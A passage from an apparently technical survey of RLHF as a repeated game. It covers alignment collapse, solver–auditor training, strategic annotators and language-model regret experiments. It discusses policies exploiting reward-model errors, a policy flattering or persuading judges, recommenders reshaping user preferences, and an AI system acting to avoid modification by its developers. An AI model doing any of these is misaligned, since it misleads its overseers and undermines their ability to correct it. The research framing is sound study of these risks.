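In the games so far, the source could change its strategy, but the learner's payoff table stayed the same. Developers who train an AI model on people's judgements can change the table. They usually use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model, the *policy*, to produce answers that score well with a second model, the *reward model*. The reward model has learned from people's judgements and is used in place of them.

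Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained against one for long enough will produce answers that exploit them. Developers therefore retrain the reward model on the policy's recent answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe this iterated RLHF as the approach that leading developers now use. One cycle goes like this:

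1. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts.
2. People, or another AI model in their place, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of d means that judges prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent.
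4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.
5. The new policy generates the answers for the next cycle.

The scores in one cycle depend on what the policy produced in earlier ones, so the reward model is part of an adaptive source.

### Where the repeated game stops fitting

| Repeated game | Iterated RLHF |
|---|---|
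| Learner | The policy and the algorithm that trains it |
| Action | An answer to a prompt |
| Source | The reward model, its judges and the developers who retrain it |
| Reward of an action | The reward model's score for an answer |
| Round | One cycle of retraining |

Within a cycle, the reward model doesn't change, so the policy faces an ordinary optimisation problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that a learner faces a fixed decision process only while the other agents are frozen. Each retraining in iterated RLHF breaks this condition.

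The theory of manipulation is of little use when the source can choose any reward model. Suppose the source wants the policy to recommend a certain product. It can score that answer 1 and every other answer 0 in every round, and a learner with low regret will soon recommend the product almost every time. The source's Stackelberg value is therefore its highest possible payoff. No algorithm can give it more, so every algorithm is non-manipulable in this game, but that doesn't prevent the source from getting the recommendations it wants.

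The algorithms also differ. Exponential weights keeps a total for every action, and the Blum–Mansour method runs one copy of an algorithm per action. Neither is practical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) allows 10¹⁶⁰ different answers of 32 tokens. A neural network computes the probabilities of all these answers from shared parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The theorems in the earlier sections don't guarantee vanishing regret for such a policy.

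Finally, developers may retrain the reward model only a few times. With ten actions and 20 rounds, the improved Blum–Mansour bound on swap regret is about 2.1 per round, more than twice the largest possible regret.

### What low regret still guarantees

A weaker guarantee does survive, and it follows directly from the definition of regret. Let r* be the reward the developers intend, r_t the reward model in cycle t, and y_t the policy's answer to some prompt. Let e_t be the largest error the reward model makes on any answer, so that |r_t(y) − r*(y)| ≤ e_t for every y. For any alternative answer y,

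r*(y) − r*(y_t) = [r_t(y) − r_t(y_t)] + [r*(y) − r_t(y)] + [r_t(y_t) − r*(y_t)].

The first bracket is what the policy would have gained in cycle t, according to the reward model, by answering y. Each of the other two is at most e_t. Summing over all cycles and choosing the best y gives

total regret in r* ≤ total regret in r_t + 2·Σ e_t.

This holds for any sequence of reward models, including one that depends on the policy's earlier answers. The same argument works for swap regret if a replacement rule f(y_t) takes the place of y.

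If the reward model misjudges answers by up to 0.05 in every cycle, the policy can therefore lose up to 0.10 in true value per cycle, however long training lasts. Suppose answer A is really worth 0.50 and answer B 0.60, but the reward model overrates A by 0.05 and underrates B by 0.05, so both score 0.55. A policy that always gives answer A has no regret as measured by r_t, but its answers are worth 0.10 less than B in every cycle.

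If developers train the policy on each reward model until its score is within g of the highest possible, the policy's regret in r* is at most g + 2e in each cycle, including the first. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference model makes g larger.

The weak point is e, because it has to bound the reward model's error on every answer the policy could give. Suppose a reward model is accurate to within 0.05 on 99 per cent of answers but overrates the rest by 0.9. Its average error is below 0.06, but a policy that finds the overrated answers can lose up to 0.95 per cycle.

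Retraining also affects the two error terms differently. The last bracket in the equation measures how much the reward model overrates the answers the policy gives, and retraining on those answers can correct this. The middle bracket measures how much the reward model underrates a better answer that the policy doesn't give, and new judgements of the policy's own answers may contain no information about that answer.

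### Whether the policy or the reward designer leads

Researchers who describe RLHF as a Stackelberg game disagree about which player leads. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader. It commits to a way of answering, and the reward model then fits the judgements of those answers. They credit this order to Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024) and report that Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use the reverse, where a reward designer moves first and the policy adapts. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) also let a designer choose rewards in anticipation of how the models will respond.

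The side that leads takes the other's reaction into account. If the policy leads, it may exploit the reward model, which reverses the roles in the earlier sections. If the designer leads, the policy responds to the designer's incentives, and steering it is the purpose of training. Ordinary RLHF fits neither case exactly, because the policy's updates treat the current reward model as fixed, and the developers may not predict how changing the reward will affect the policy.

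*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains two policies without a reward model. One answers first, and the other sees this answer and tries to improve on it. The paper avoids a reward model because people's combined preferences may not fit any single score. Suppose 40 per cent of judges rank three answers A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

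No reward r* can represent this cycle, so the bound above does not apply. A reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B and of B with C would rank A first, but training on other pairs would put a different answer first. In the two-policy game, the first policy picks A, the answer that loses by the smallest margin, and the second policy replies with C, which 60 per cent of judges prefer to A. In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the second policy consistently outperformed a policy trained with RLHF.

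### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call it *alignment collapse* when the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. A small example shows how training can go wrong even when the reward model correctly scores every answer the policy gives.

Suppose an answer is a length y between 0 and 2, and its true value is 2y − y². The best length is 1, with a value of 1. The reward model can only represent a straight line through the origin, so its score is w·y. After each small change in the policy, retraining sets w to 2 − y, so that the score of the current answer equals its true value. The policy maximizes the score minus a penalty of 0.1y² for departing from a reference length of 0.

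Standard training treats w as fixed and lengthens the answer while the *standard gradient*, w − 0.2y, is positive. But lengthening the answer also lowers w at the next retraining, which reduces the policy's score. This effect on the score is the *steering term*, here −y.

| Length y | True value | w | Standard gradient | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.40 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
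| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

Standard training passes the best length and stops at 1.67, where the true value is 0.56. If training also included the steering term, the policy would stop at 0.91, where the true value is 0.99. At a length of 1.67, the reward model gives the best answer a score of 0.33 instead of 1. Retraining on the policy's own answers doesn't correct this underrating of an answer the policy doesn't use.

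The two outcomes differ in the same way that external regret and policy regret do. At a length of 1.67, no other length would do better against the current reward model. A shorter answer would do better only after the reward model had adapted to it.

Gauthier and colleagues derive the steering term for general reward models. They show that a policy that anticipates retraining in effect maximises

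current score + ⟨g, I(y)⟩.

The vector I(y), the *influence* of answer y, is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if the training data gave y slightly more weight. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would most raise the average score of the policy's answers. Their product measures how much giving answer y would raise or lower the policy's scores after retraining.

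Calculating I(y) exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues replace this with a simpler correction, which for squared errors is

−(score − true value) × (squared length of the score's gradient).

In *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), the correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. Since nobody knows the true value in practice, a second version, *lookahead FPO*, estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as overrated and penalises it further.

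This approach assumes that retraining moves the reward model towards the truth. A foresighted policy maximises the score it will get after retraining, which matches the true value only if the judges are right and the reward model can represent their judgements. If the judges can be persuaded, foresight could lead the policy to persuade them. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk when they describe flattery as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

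### Evidence for the remedy

In their main simulation, an answer is a point in ten dimensions, and its true value falls sharply with distance from one target. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and it retrains on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 cycles, standard training first moved towards the target and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Results were similar across five random seeds. But only FPO had access to the true values.

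Two simpler changes also worked in this simulation. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely prevented the collapse. Keeping all past answers in the training data let standard training come close to the target, although increasing the number of stored answers from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's training problem has a single best solution and curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during training. Still, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical directions).

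They also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In each of 500 cycles, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the method trained it on the answer with the highest score after any correction. A frozen copy of the same language model stood in for human judges. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

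| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the judge's values, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO using the judge's values, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The best-performing version used the stand-in judge when choosing among the eight answers, while standard training used only the reward model, so some of that version's advantage may come from the extra information. Lookahead FPO gives a fairer comparison, but its lead is small. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training runs used the same random seed.

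It is also unclear how closely this experiment resembles RLHF with human judges. The stand-in judge rated answers by the probability the frozen language model assigned to their words, rather than by their truthfulness. The comparisons leave out the policy before training, so they don't show whether standard training made the policy worse.

### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply economic theories of law enforcement and give the leading role to a designer, who sets the rewards for two learners. A *solver* writes answers, and an *auditor* decides whether to check them. But punishing bad answers can also weaken the auditor's incentive to look for them.

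Suppose the solver gets 1 if it passes unpunished and −1 if the auditor catches it giving a bad answer. A bad answer also gives the solver an extra benefit of 0.5, because training can reward answers that only sound convincing. The auditor gets 1 for a catch, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and pays 0.1 for every audit. In equilibrium, each side's behaviour leaves the other indifferent between its options:

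share of good answers = (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 60 per cent

share of answers audited = 0.5/[1 − (−1)] = 25 per cent.

| Rewards | Good answers | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 25% |
| Solver gets −3 instead of −1 when caught | 60% | 12.5% |
| Auditor gets 2 instead of 1 for a catch | 76% | 25% |

At equilibrium, a harsher penalty halves the number of audits but leaves the share of good answers unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues note that researchers who study inspections call this the paradox of penalties. Learning algorithms do not necessarily settle at this equilibrium, and the designer's preferred outcome, good answers with no audits, is not an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the two models near a good outcome.

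They tested the idea on programming tasks, with two copies of a language model of 7 billion parameters. The solver could write code or abstain. The auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug, or abstain. Training consisted of 80 rounds:

1. A controller picks one of eight *reward profiles*, which are tables of rewards for both models.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed.
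3. The auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
4. The controller evaluates both models on separate tasks and updates its estimate for the profile it chose.

The evaluation gives 1 for a correct solution that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a bug the auditor catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught bug. The controller is a bandit learner, and its choices affect its later rewards because each profile changes the models that the next one trains. Standard bandit guarantees don't account for this effect. Agarwal and colleagues only partly address it, by giving older results less weight.

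| Training method | Incorrect solutions, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Solver alone | 0.622 |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Both models, fixed default profile | 0.598 |
| Both models, profiles chosen by the controller | 0.286 |

The last figure is 52 per cent below the best alternative. The auditor abstained 99.7 per cent of the time by round 46 under the fixed default profile, as the theory of inspections suggests.

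Most of the improvement seems to come from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to attempt every task, it failed on 58 per cent of them. It failed on 86 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise have skipped, so it had mostly abstained where it would have failed. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the forced solver failed on 85 per cent, about the same as the original model.

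When the solver could abstain, the share of incorrect solutions on LiveCodeBench was 0.57, compared with 0.84 for fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But the solver abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall and scored below the untrained model on the designer's own scale. Training the solver alone with a small reward for abstaining reduced the share of incorrect solutions to 0.01, but this was because the solver abstained on 97.5 per cent of tasks.

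### The dispute over the baselines

In an online discussion, a reader questioned whether the fixed default profile was a strong baseline. A profile may do well as one of eight in rotation but badly when used alone throughout training. The reader suggested comparing the controller with a fixed profile made from the weighted average of the profiles it chose.

One author replied that the baselines used the same amount of training and included the controller's most popular profile. The author welcomed the suggested comparison but didn't expect it to change the results, and argued that even if the average did well, finding it would still require running the controller.

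The figures in the current version of the paper weaken this defence. The default profile ranks third of eight by estimated value but seventh by how often the controller chose it. The controller chose every profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates for them ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. It therefore used the profiles almost equally, and anyone could approximate the weighted average by averaging the eight tables before training:

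| Reward setting | Default profile | Plain average | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward for abstaining | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Auditor's penalty when its test misses a bug | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Auditor's penalty for abstaining on buggy code | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The default profile failed to keep the auditor checking, and the average gives the auditor more reason to do so. The average might be a stronger baseline, although training on averaged rewards may not have the same effect as alternating between profiles. Choosing a profile at random each round would be another useful comparison, because it would show whether the controller's choices matter or variety is enough. Agarwal and colleagues ran each main method only once, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

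The reader also objected that the method assumes a reliable way to check answers. In these experiments, the controller could measure the intended reward directly by running test programs, but most uses of RLHF have no direct measure of it.

For such tasks, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The solver would face some risk even if the auditor flagged nothing. But suppose the judge reviews 5 per cent of unflagged answers and rejects 90 per cent of bad answers and 10 per cent of good ones. An unflagged bad answer is then only 4 percentage points more likely to be punished than an unflagged good one. To deter bad answers, the difference between the solver's reward and its punishment would have to be more than 25 times what it gains from a bad answer.

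### Rewards that the policy can influence

The transfer bound assumes that the intended reward r* stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies AI systems that can change what people want. It treats a person's current reward function as part of the state of the world, so the system's actions can alter it.

Suppose a person rates calm news at 0.6 and angry news at 0.4. After weeks of seeing angry news, they rate calm news at 0.3 and angry news at 0.9. A recommender that always shows angry news then earns 0.9 by the person's new standards but 0.4 by the old ones. Calculating regret doesn't determine which standard to use. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment in such cases and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

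They also found that making a system plan less far ahead can partly reduce unwanted influence. Gauthier and colleagues instead recommend more foresight, which helps when the reward model adapts but the judges' standards stay fixed. When the policy can also change those standards, foresight increases its incentive to change them.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a related open problem. In most economic models, the party that sends information has a fixed objective, but developers can modify an AI system's objective in response to its past actions. A system with information about its own training might therefore act in ways that avoid modification. AISI asks how this would affect debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. It also asks how the trade-off between safety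 and usefulness would change if systems were trained to disregard the future.

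## Feedback from annotators with interests of their own

The judges in the last section could be wrong, but they didn't try to steer the result. Annotators who care how the trained model behaves may try to. Someone who likes blunt answers, for example, can exaggerate that preference in their feedback to outweigh colleagues who prefer tact. The source of feedback is then a group of people who each want the model to favour their own preferences, and the learner is the system that combines their feedback.

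### Three annotators and one attribute

Suppose three annotators say how formal a model's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ideal points are 20, 40 and 45, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. The system uses the average, which is 35 if everyone is honest. The third annotator can move the average to 45 by reporting 75, because (20 + 40 + 75)/3 = 45.

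The other two can exaggerate as well. The only reports that nobody would want to change are 0, 20 and 100, which average 40. The first annotator would still like a lower result and the third a higher one, but they are already at opposite ends of the scale. The result is a reasonable compromise, but nobody could work out the annotators' real preferences from these reports.

Now suppose the system uses the median, the middle of the three reports. With honest reports it is 40. If the third annotator reports 75 or 100, the median stays at 40. If they report 30, it drops to 30, which is further from their ideal. The first annotator is in the same position on the other side, and the second already has what they want. A method is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is best for every annotator whatever the others report. (Non-manipulability, by contrast, limits what a source can gain above its Stackelberg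 value.)

### Exaggeration in comparisons

In RLHF, annotators usually compare answers instead of naming an ideal point. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for data that developers collect once. Every answer has d features, such as length or politeness. Each of k annotators has a weight for every feature, and their reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Each annotator labels n fixed pairs of answers, choosing one answer over the other with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic annotator labels the pairs as if their weights were different. The developers want to maximise *welfare*, the average of the annotators' true rewards.

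A label only records which answer is better, but annotators can still exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently. If two answers differ by 0.1 in reward, an honest annotator picks the better one about 52 per cent of the time. An annotator pretending to care ten times as much picks it 73 per cent of the time.

A two-person example shows that maximising estimated welfare is not strategyproof. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, and answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. The total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system should choose A. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The system then chooses B, and annotator 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening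 and colleagues give a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related incentive. Standard RLHF combines preferences much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each option ranked below it. Under such a rule, a voter can help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last.

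One strategic annotator can do great damage. Suppose ten annotators give the first feature a weight of 0.1 and ignore everything else, while an eleventh gives only the second feature a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9999 of the first feature. Answer B has 0.01 of the second and 0.99995 of a third feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh annotator now claims to care only about the third feature:

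| | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Rewards as reported | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

The system picks B. Ten annotators lose about 0.1 each so that another gains 0.01, and replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers can make the outcome arbitrarily poor. But the example requires the other ten to have weak preferences. If each of them had given the first feature a weight of 1, A's total would have been almost 10, and the false report could not have outweighed it.

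### What strategyproofness costs

Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Other answers are worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, while any one annotator's favourite has a total value of about 1.

A strategyproof method can't be relied on to find the compromise. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if people can have any preferences, a rule that chooses among three or more options without randomising is strategyproof only if it always follows the same voter. A strategyproof rule that randomises can only pick at random among rules that each follow one voter or consider only two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use these results to prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible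 welfare, or 10 per cent with ten annotators. More data doesn't help, because the loss remains even if the system knows every preference exactly.

Preventing lies can reduce welfare, but the worst losses may be rare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and follows their preferences. No one gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they want the system to follow their true preferences. In theory, the welfare loss has no upper limit, and it is largest when a small group cares strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. But the loss was limited in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

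Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels becomes strategyproof if annotators always pick the answer they prefer and the mix of queries is the same in training and in use. Labels then don't show how strong a preference is, so annotators can't exaggerate it. The analysis leaves out errors from estimating preferences with a limited number of labels.

### A median for many features

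Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to many features with an algorithm that works in three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their own labels, with a confidence region around the estimate.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately. Since the true weights could lie anywhere in their regions, this gives a set of possible medians.
3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable medians in the set.

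In the example with eleven annotators, the median weight of the third feature is 0 whatever the eleventh annotator claims, so the system chooses A if the estimates are accurate.

The guarantee requires that the policy can change each feature's average level without affecting the others. The best policy then raises features with a positive median weight, and lowers those with a negative one, as far as possible. This policy depends only on the sign of each median, and an annotator who wants more of a feature can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating.

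If the policy has to trade one feature against another, the median may again reward lying. Suppose it must choose between detailed answers and warm ones:

| | Weight of detail | Weight of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The system chooses warmth, although annotator 1 slightly prefers detail. If annotator 1 reports a weight of 0 for warmth, the median weight for warmth falls to 0.20 and the system chooses detail.

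Even when the assumption holds, estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. By misreporting, an annotator can gain at most on the order of κ·√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of labels n halves this bound. The factor κ is small if the annotator's comparisons are informative about every policy that could result.

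If the annotators are honest, welfare falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data covers the best policy. The first term is the gap between the median and the average, and the second comes from estimation errors. Halving both takes four times as many annotators, each labelling 64 times as many pairs.

The first term also requires the distribution of annotators' weights to have equal median and mean. The published proof omits this assumption and treats the absence of heavy tails as enough for the median to approach the average as the number of annotators grows. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 per cent give it −0.9. The average is −0.3, but the median stays at 0.1 however many annotators take part, so the method promotes a feature that lowers welfare.

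### Weighting annotators by later evidence

When feedback arrives repeatedly, the system may be able to check earlier reports. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, treat the system as a learner that wants to do nearly as well as if it had always followed the most accurate of N annotators. Each of T rounds goes like this:

1. Every annotator reports a probability x that the first of two answers is better.
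2. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it.
3. Customers use the model, and their experience reveals an outcome p, which is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 otherwise.
4. The system multiplies each annotator's weight by 1 − α·(x − p)², where α is a small step size.

With several pairs per round, the update uses the average squared error. All annotators start with the same weight, and each wants as much weight as possible over the whole game. An annotator who believes that the first answer is better with probability q expects a squared error of

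q·(1 − x)² + (1 − q)·x² = (x − q)² + q·(1 − q),

which is smallest when x = q. For q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21 and a claim of certainty has 0.30.

Exponential weights would instead multiply the weight by e^(−η·(x − p)²), where η is the learning rate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that this rule is not truthful. If η is 1, the annotator who believes 0.7 would do best to report about 0.81. At a more typical rate of 0.05, the best report is 0.704, so the incentive to exaggerate is tiny.

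With the right step size, the total squared error of Hao and Duan's weighted average exceeds that of the best annotator by at most

3·√(T·ln N / 2).

Plain averaging can't achieve this because it never learns whom to trust. Suppose one of five annotators always reports the true outcome and the other four always report 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Total squared error |
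|---|---|
| Plain average | 160 |
| Median | 250 |
| Weights updated from outcomes | 21 |
| Best annotator | 0 |

The average is off by 0.4 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under the weighted method, the accurate annotator's share of the total weight rises from 20 per cent to 39 per cent after 100 rounds and 97 per cent after 500.

The general guarantee takes longer to become useful. Hao and Duan mention weekly updates as an example. With ten annotators, their bound after a year of weekly updates is about 0.45 per round, whereas a system that always answers 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. The bound would take about 80 years to fall to 0.05.

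Hao and Duan call the median untruthful, while Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on it, because the two papers assume annotators have different aims. If annotators only want the system to select their report, they all do best by reporting the same number, whatever they believe. If they care about the resulting model, the median can make honest reporting their best strategy.

Weights based on accuracy have the opposite weakness. An annotator who cares about the model could report honestly for a long time to gain weight and then misreport on the comparisons that matter most to them. The truthfulness proof doesn't cover this, because it assumes annotators want only weight.

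The 2026 paper also covers a system that can ask only one annotator per round, and its regret is again of order √T. If the later check is wrong with probability e, annotators shift their reports by at most e, and the bound on average regret rises by 2e. The checks come from sources such as road sensors, and Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such checks.

Measuring annotators' agreement with the majority is a poor substitute for checking their answers, since they can then make their feedback count for more by siding with the majority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them immediately.

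### A limited number of corrupted labels

In work on corrupted feedback, an adversary may flip labels for any reason, but only up to a limit C. A strategic annotator, who misreports only when they benefit from it, could do so on every comparison.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison in each of K episodes. The comparison is between what the learner just did and a fixed reference. The adversary sees the honest label before deciding whether to flip it. If the learner maximises expected reward and knows how its actions change its situation, its total regret is at most of order

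(d/κ)·√K + d·C/κ,

apart from logarithms and smaller terms. Here κ is a lower limit on the slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The bound is larger for a learner that cares only about its worst outcomes. If it considers the worst 10 per cent, the first term roughly triples and the second grows tenfold.

A false label does the most harm on comparisons where the learner's estimates are uncertain, so the method gives these comparisons less weight and sets each weight before the label arrives. According to *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), a standard method without such weights can have regret of order C·√K, capped at order K. With K = 10,000 episodes and C = 100 flipped labels, and ignoring d, κ and constants, that is 10,000, compared with 200 for the weighted method.

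Regret per episode vanishes only if C grows more slowly than K, as it does for the manipulation budgets that Güçlü and colleagues studied. If eleven annotators label equally often, each supplies about 9 per cent of the labels. If one of them misreports throughout, the number of false labels may grow in proportion to K, and the bound no longer guarantees vanishing regret. The same limit applies to data collected in advance. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the best possible guarantees in related offline problems worsen in proportion to the fraction of data that is corrupted.

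### What counts as the truth

The guarantees rest on different assumptions about what is true and how much of it the system eventually sees:

| Work | What is true | What the system sees |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Each annotator has fixed weights of their own | Only the labels |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Each person has fixed weights of their own | The preferences people report |
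| Hao and Duan | Each comparison has one correct answer | The correct answer, after the round |
| Ni and Lai | One set of weights explains all honest labels | Labels, some of them false, and an upper limit on C |

Hao and Duan's method therefore suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. If annotators disagree about how formal an answer should be, customers' experience may favour the majority, in which case the method gives less weight to an honest annotator with unusual preferences. Ni and Lai's model has a similar problem, because it treats honest labels that reflect a different taste as corrupted.

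Annotators may not even have fixed preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct an answer on the spot from the context or respond without having an opinion. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If an annotator's answers depend on the context, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method would estimate weights that the annotator doesn't have, and it would be unclear what honest reporting means.

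## Regret and exploitability of language-model agents

The guarantees in the earlier sections protect a deployed language-model agent only if it has low regret. Such an agent can adapt when its developers update its weights. It can also adapt *in context*, changing its choices in response to a growing record of earlier rounds in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Most measurements of regret concern adaptation in context.

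### Measuring regret in context

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave language models a repeated decision task. Each round goes like this:

1. The prompt lists the loss of every action in all earlier rounds. (A loss is a negative reward, so lower is better.)
2. The model replies with a probability for each action.
3. The experimenters reveal the new losses and add them to the prompt.

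The prompt tells the model to use the history, but it doesn't explain how or ask for low regret.

A finite experiment cannot show that regret per round tends to zero, so Park and colleagues use two statistical tests. The first counts how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, 18 or more falls in 24 comparisons would occur about 1 per cent of the time. The second fits total regret to n^β, where n is the number of rounds. A β below 1 suggests that total regret grows more slowly than n.

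A learner can pass both tests even if its regret per round doesn't approach zero. For example, if its total regret after t rounds is t + 1, its regret per round falls every round but stays above 1, and the fitted β is below 1. The tests also cover only the loss sequences in the experiment, while the theorems require low regret on every sequence.

### Results for GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct and Llama-3-70B-instruct on losses that were random or followed a straight line or a wave. The models also played six well-known types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 random games with three or four players. Regret grew more slowly than n in most cases, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms.

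In the longest runs, of 500 rounds, the prompt gave GPT-4o only the total loss of each action. The fitted values of β were:

| Losses | GPT-4o | Follow the regularised leader | Perturbed follow the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

These differences matter over long horizons. Halving the regret per round takes about 100 times as many rounds at β = 0.85, but only about six times as many at β = 0.60.

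GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did badly against a simple adaptive source. In each round, the source assigns a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model is more likely to choose, and 0 to the other. If the likelier action has probability p, the model loses 10p on average. Since only one action gets the loss of 10 each round, the better action averages a loss of at most 5. A model that always gives its likelier action a probability of 0.9 therefore has regret of at least 4 per round. To keep its regret low, a model must keep the two probabilities close to equal. Neither test could rule out that the two models' regret grew in proportion to n.

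The same happened with a noisy sequence in which the better action alternated between the two. When the alternation was perfectly regular, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and had low regret. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would behave.

Park and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the successes. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the training data, a model that learns to predict good decisions from noisy evidence behaves like perturbed follow the leader. A fitted version of the theory matched GPT-4's behaviour where its regret was low, but not in the two failures. If the theory is right, low external regret would not protect such a model from manipulation, because perturbed follow the leader is mean-based.

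### What the model sees of the history

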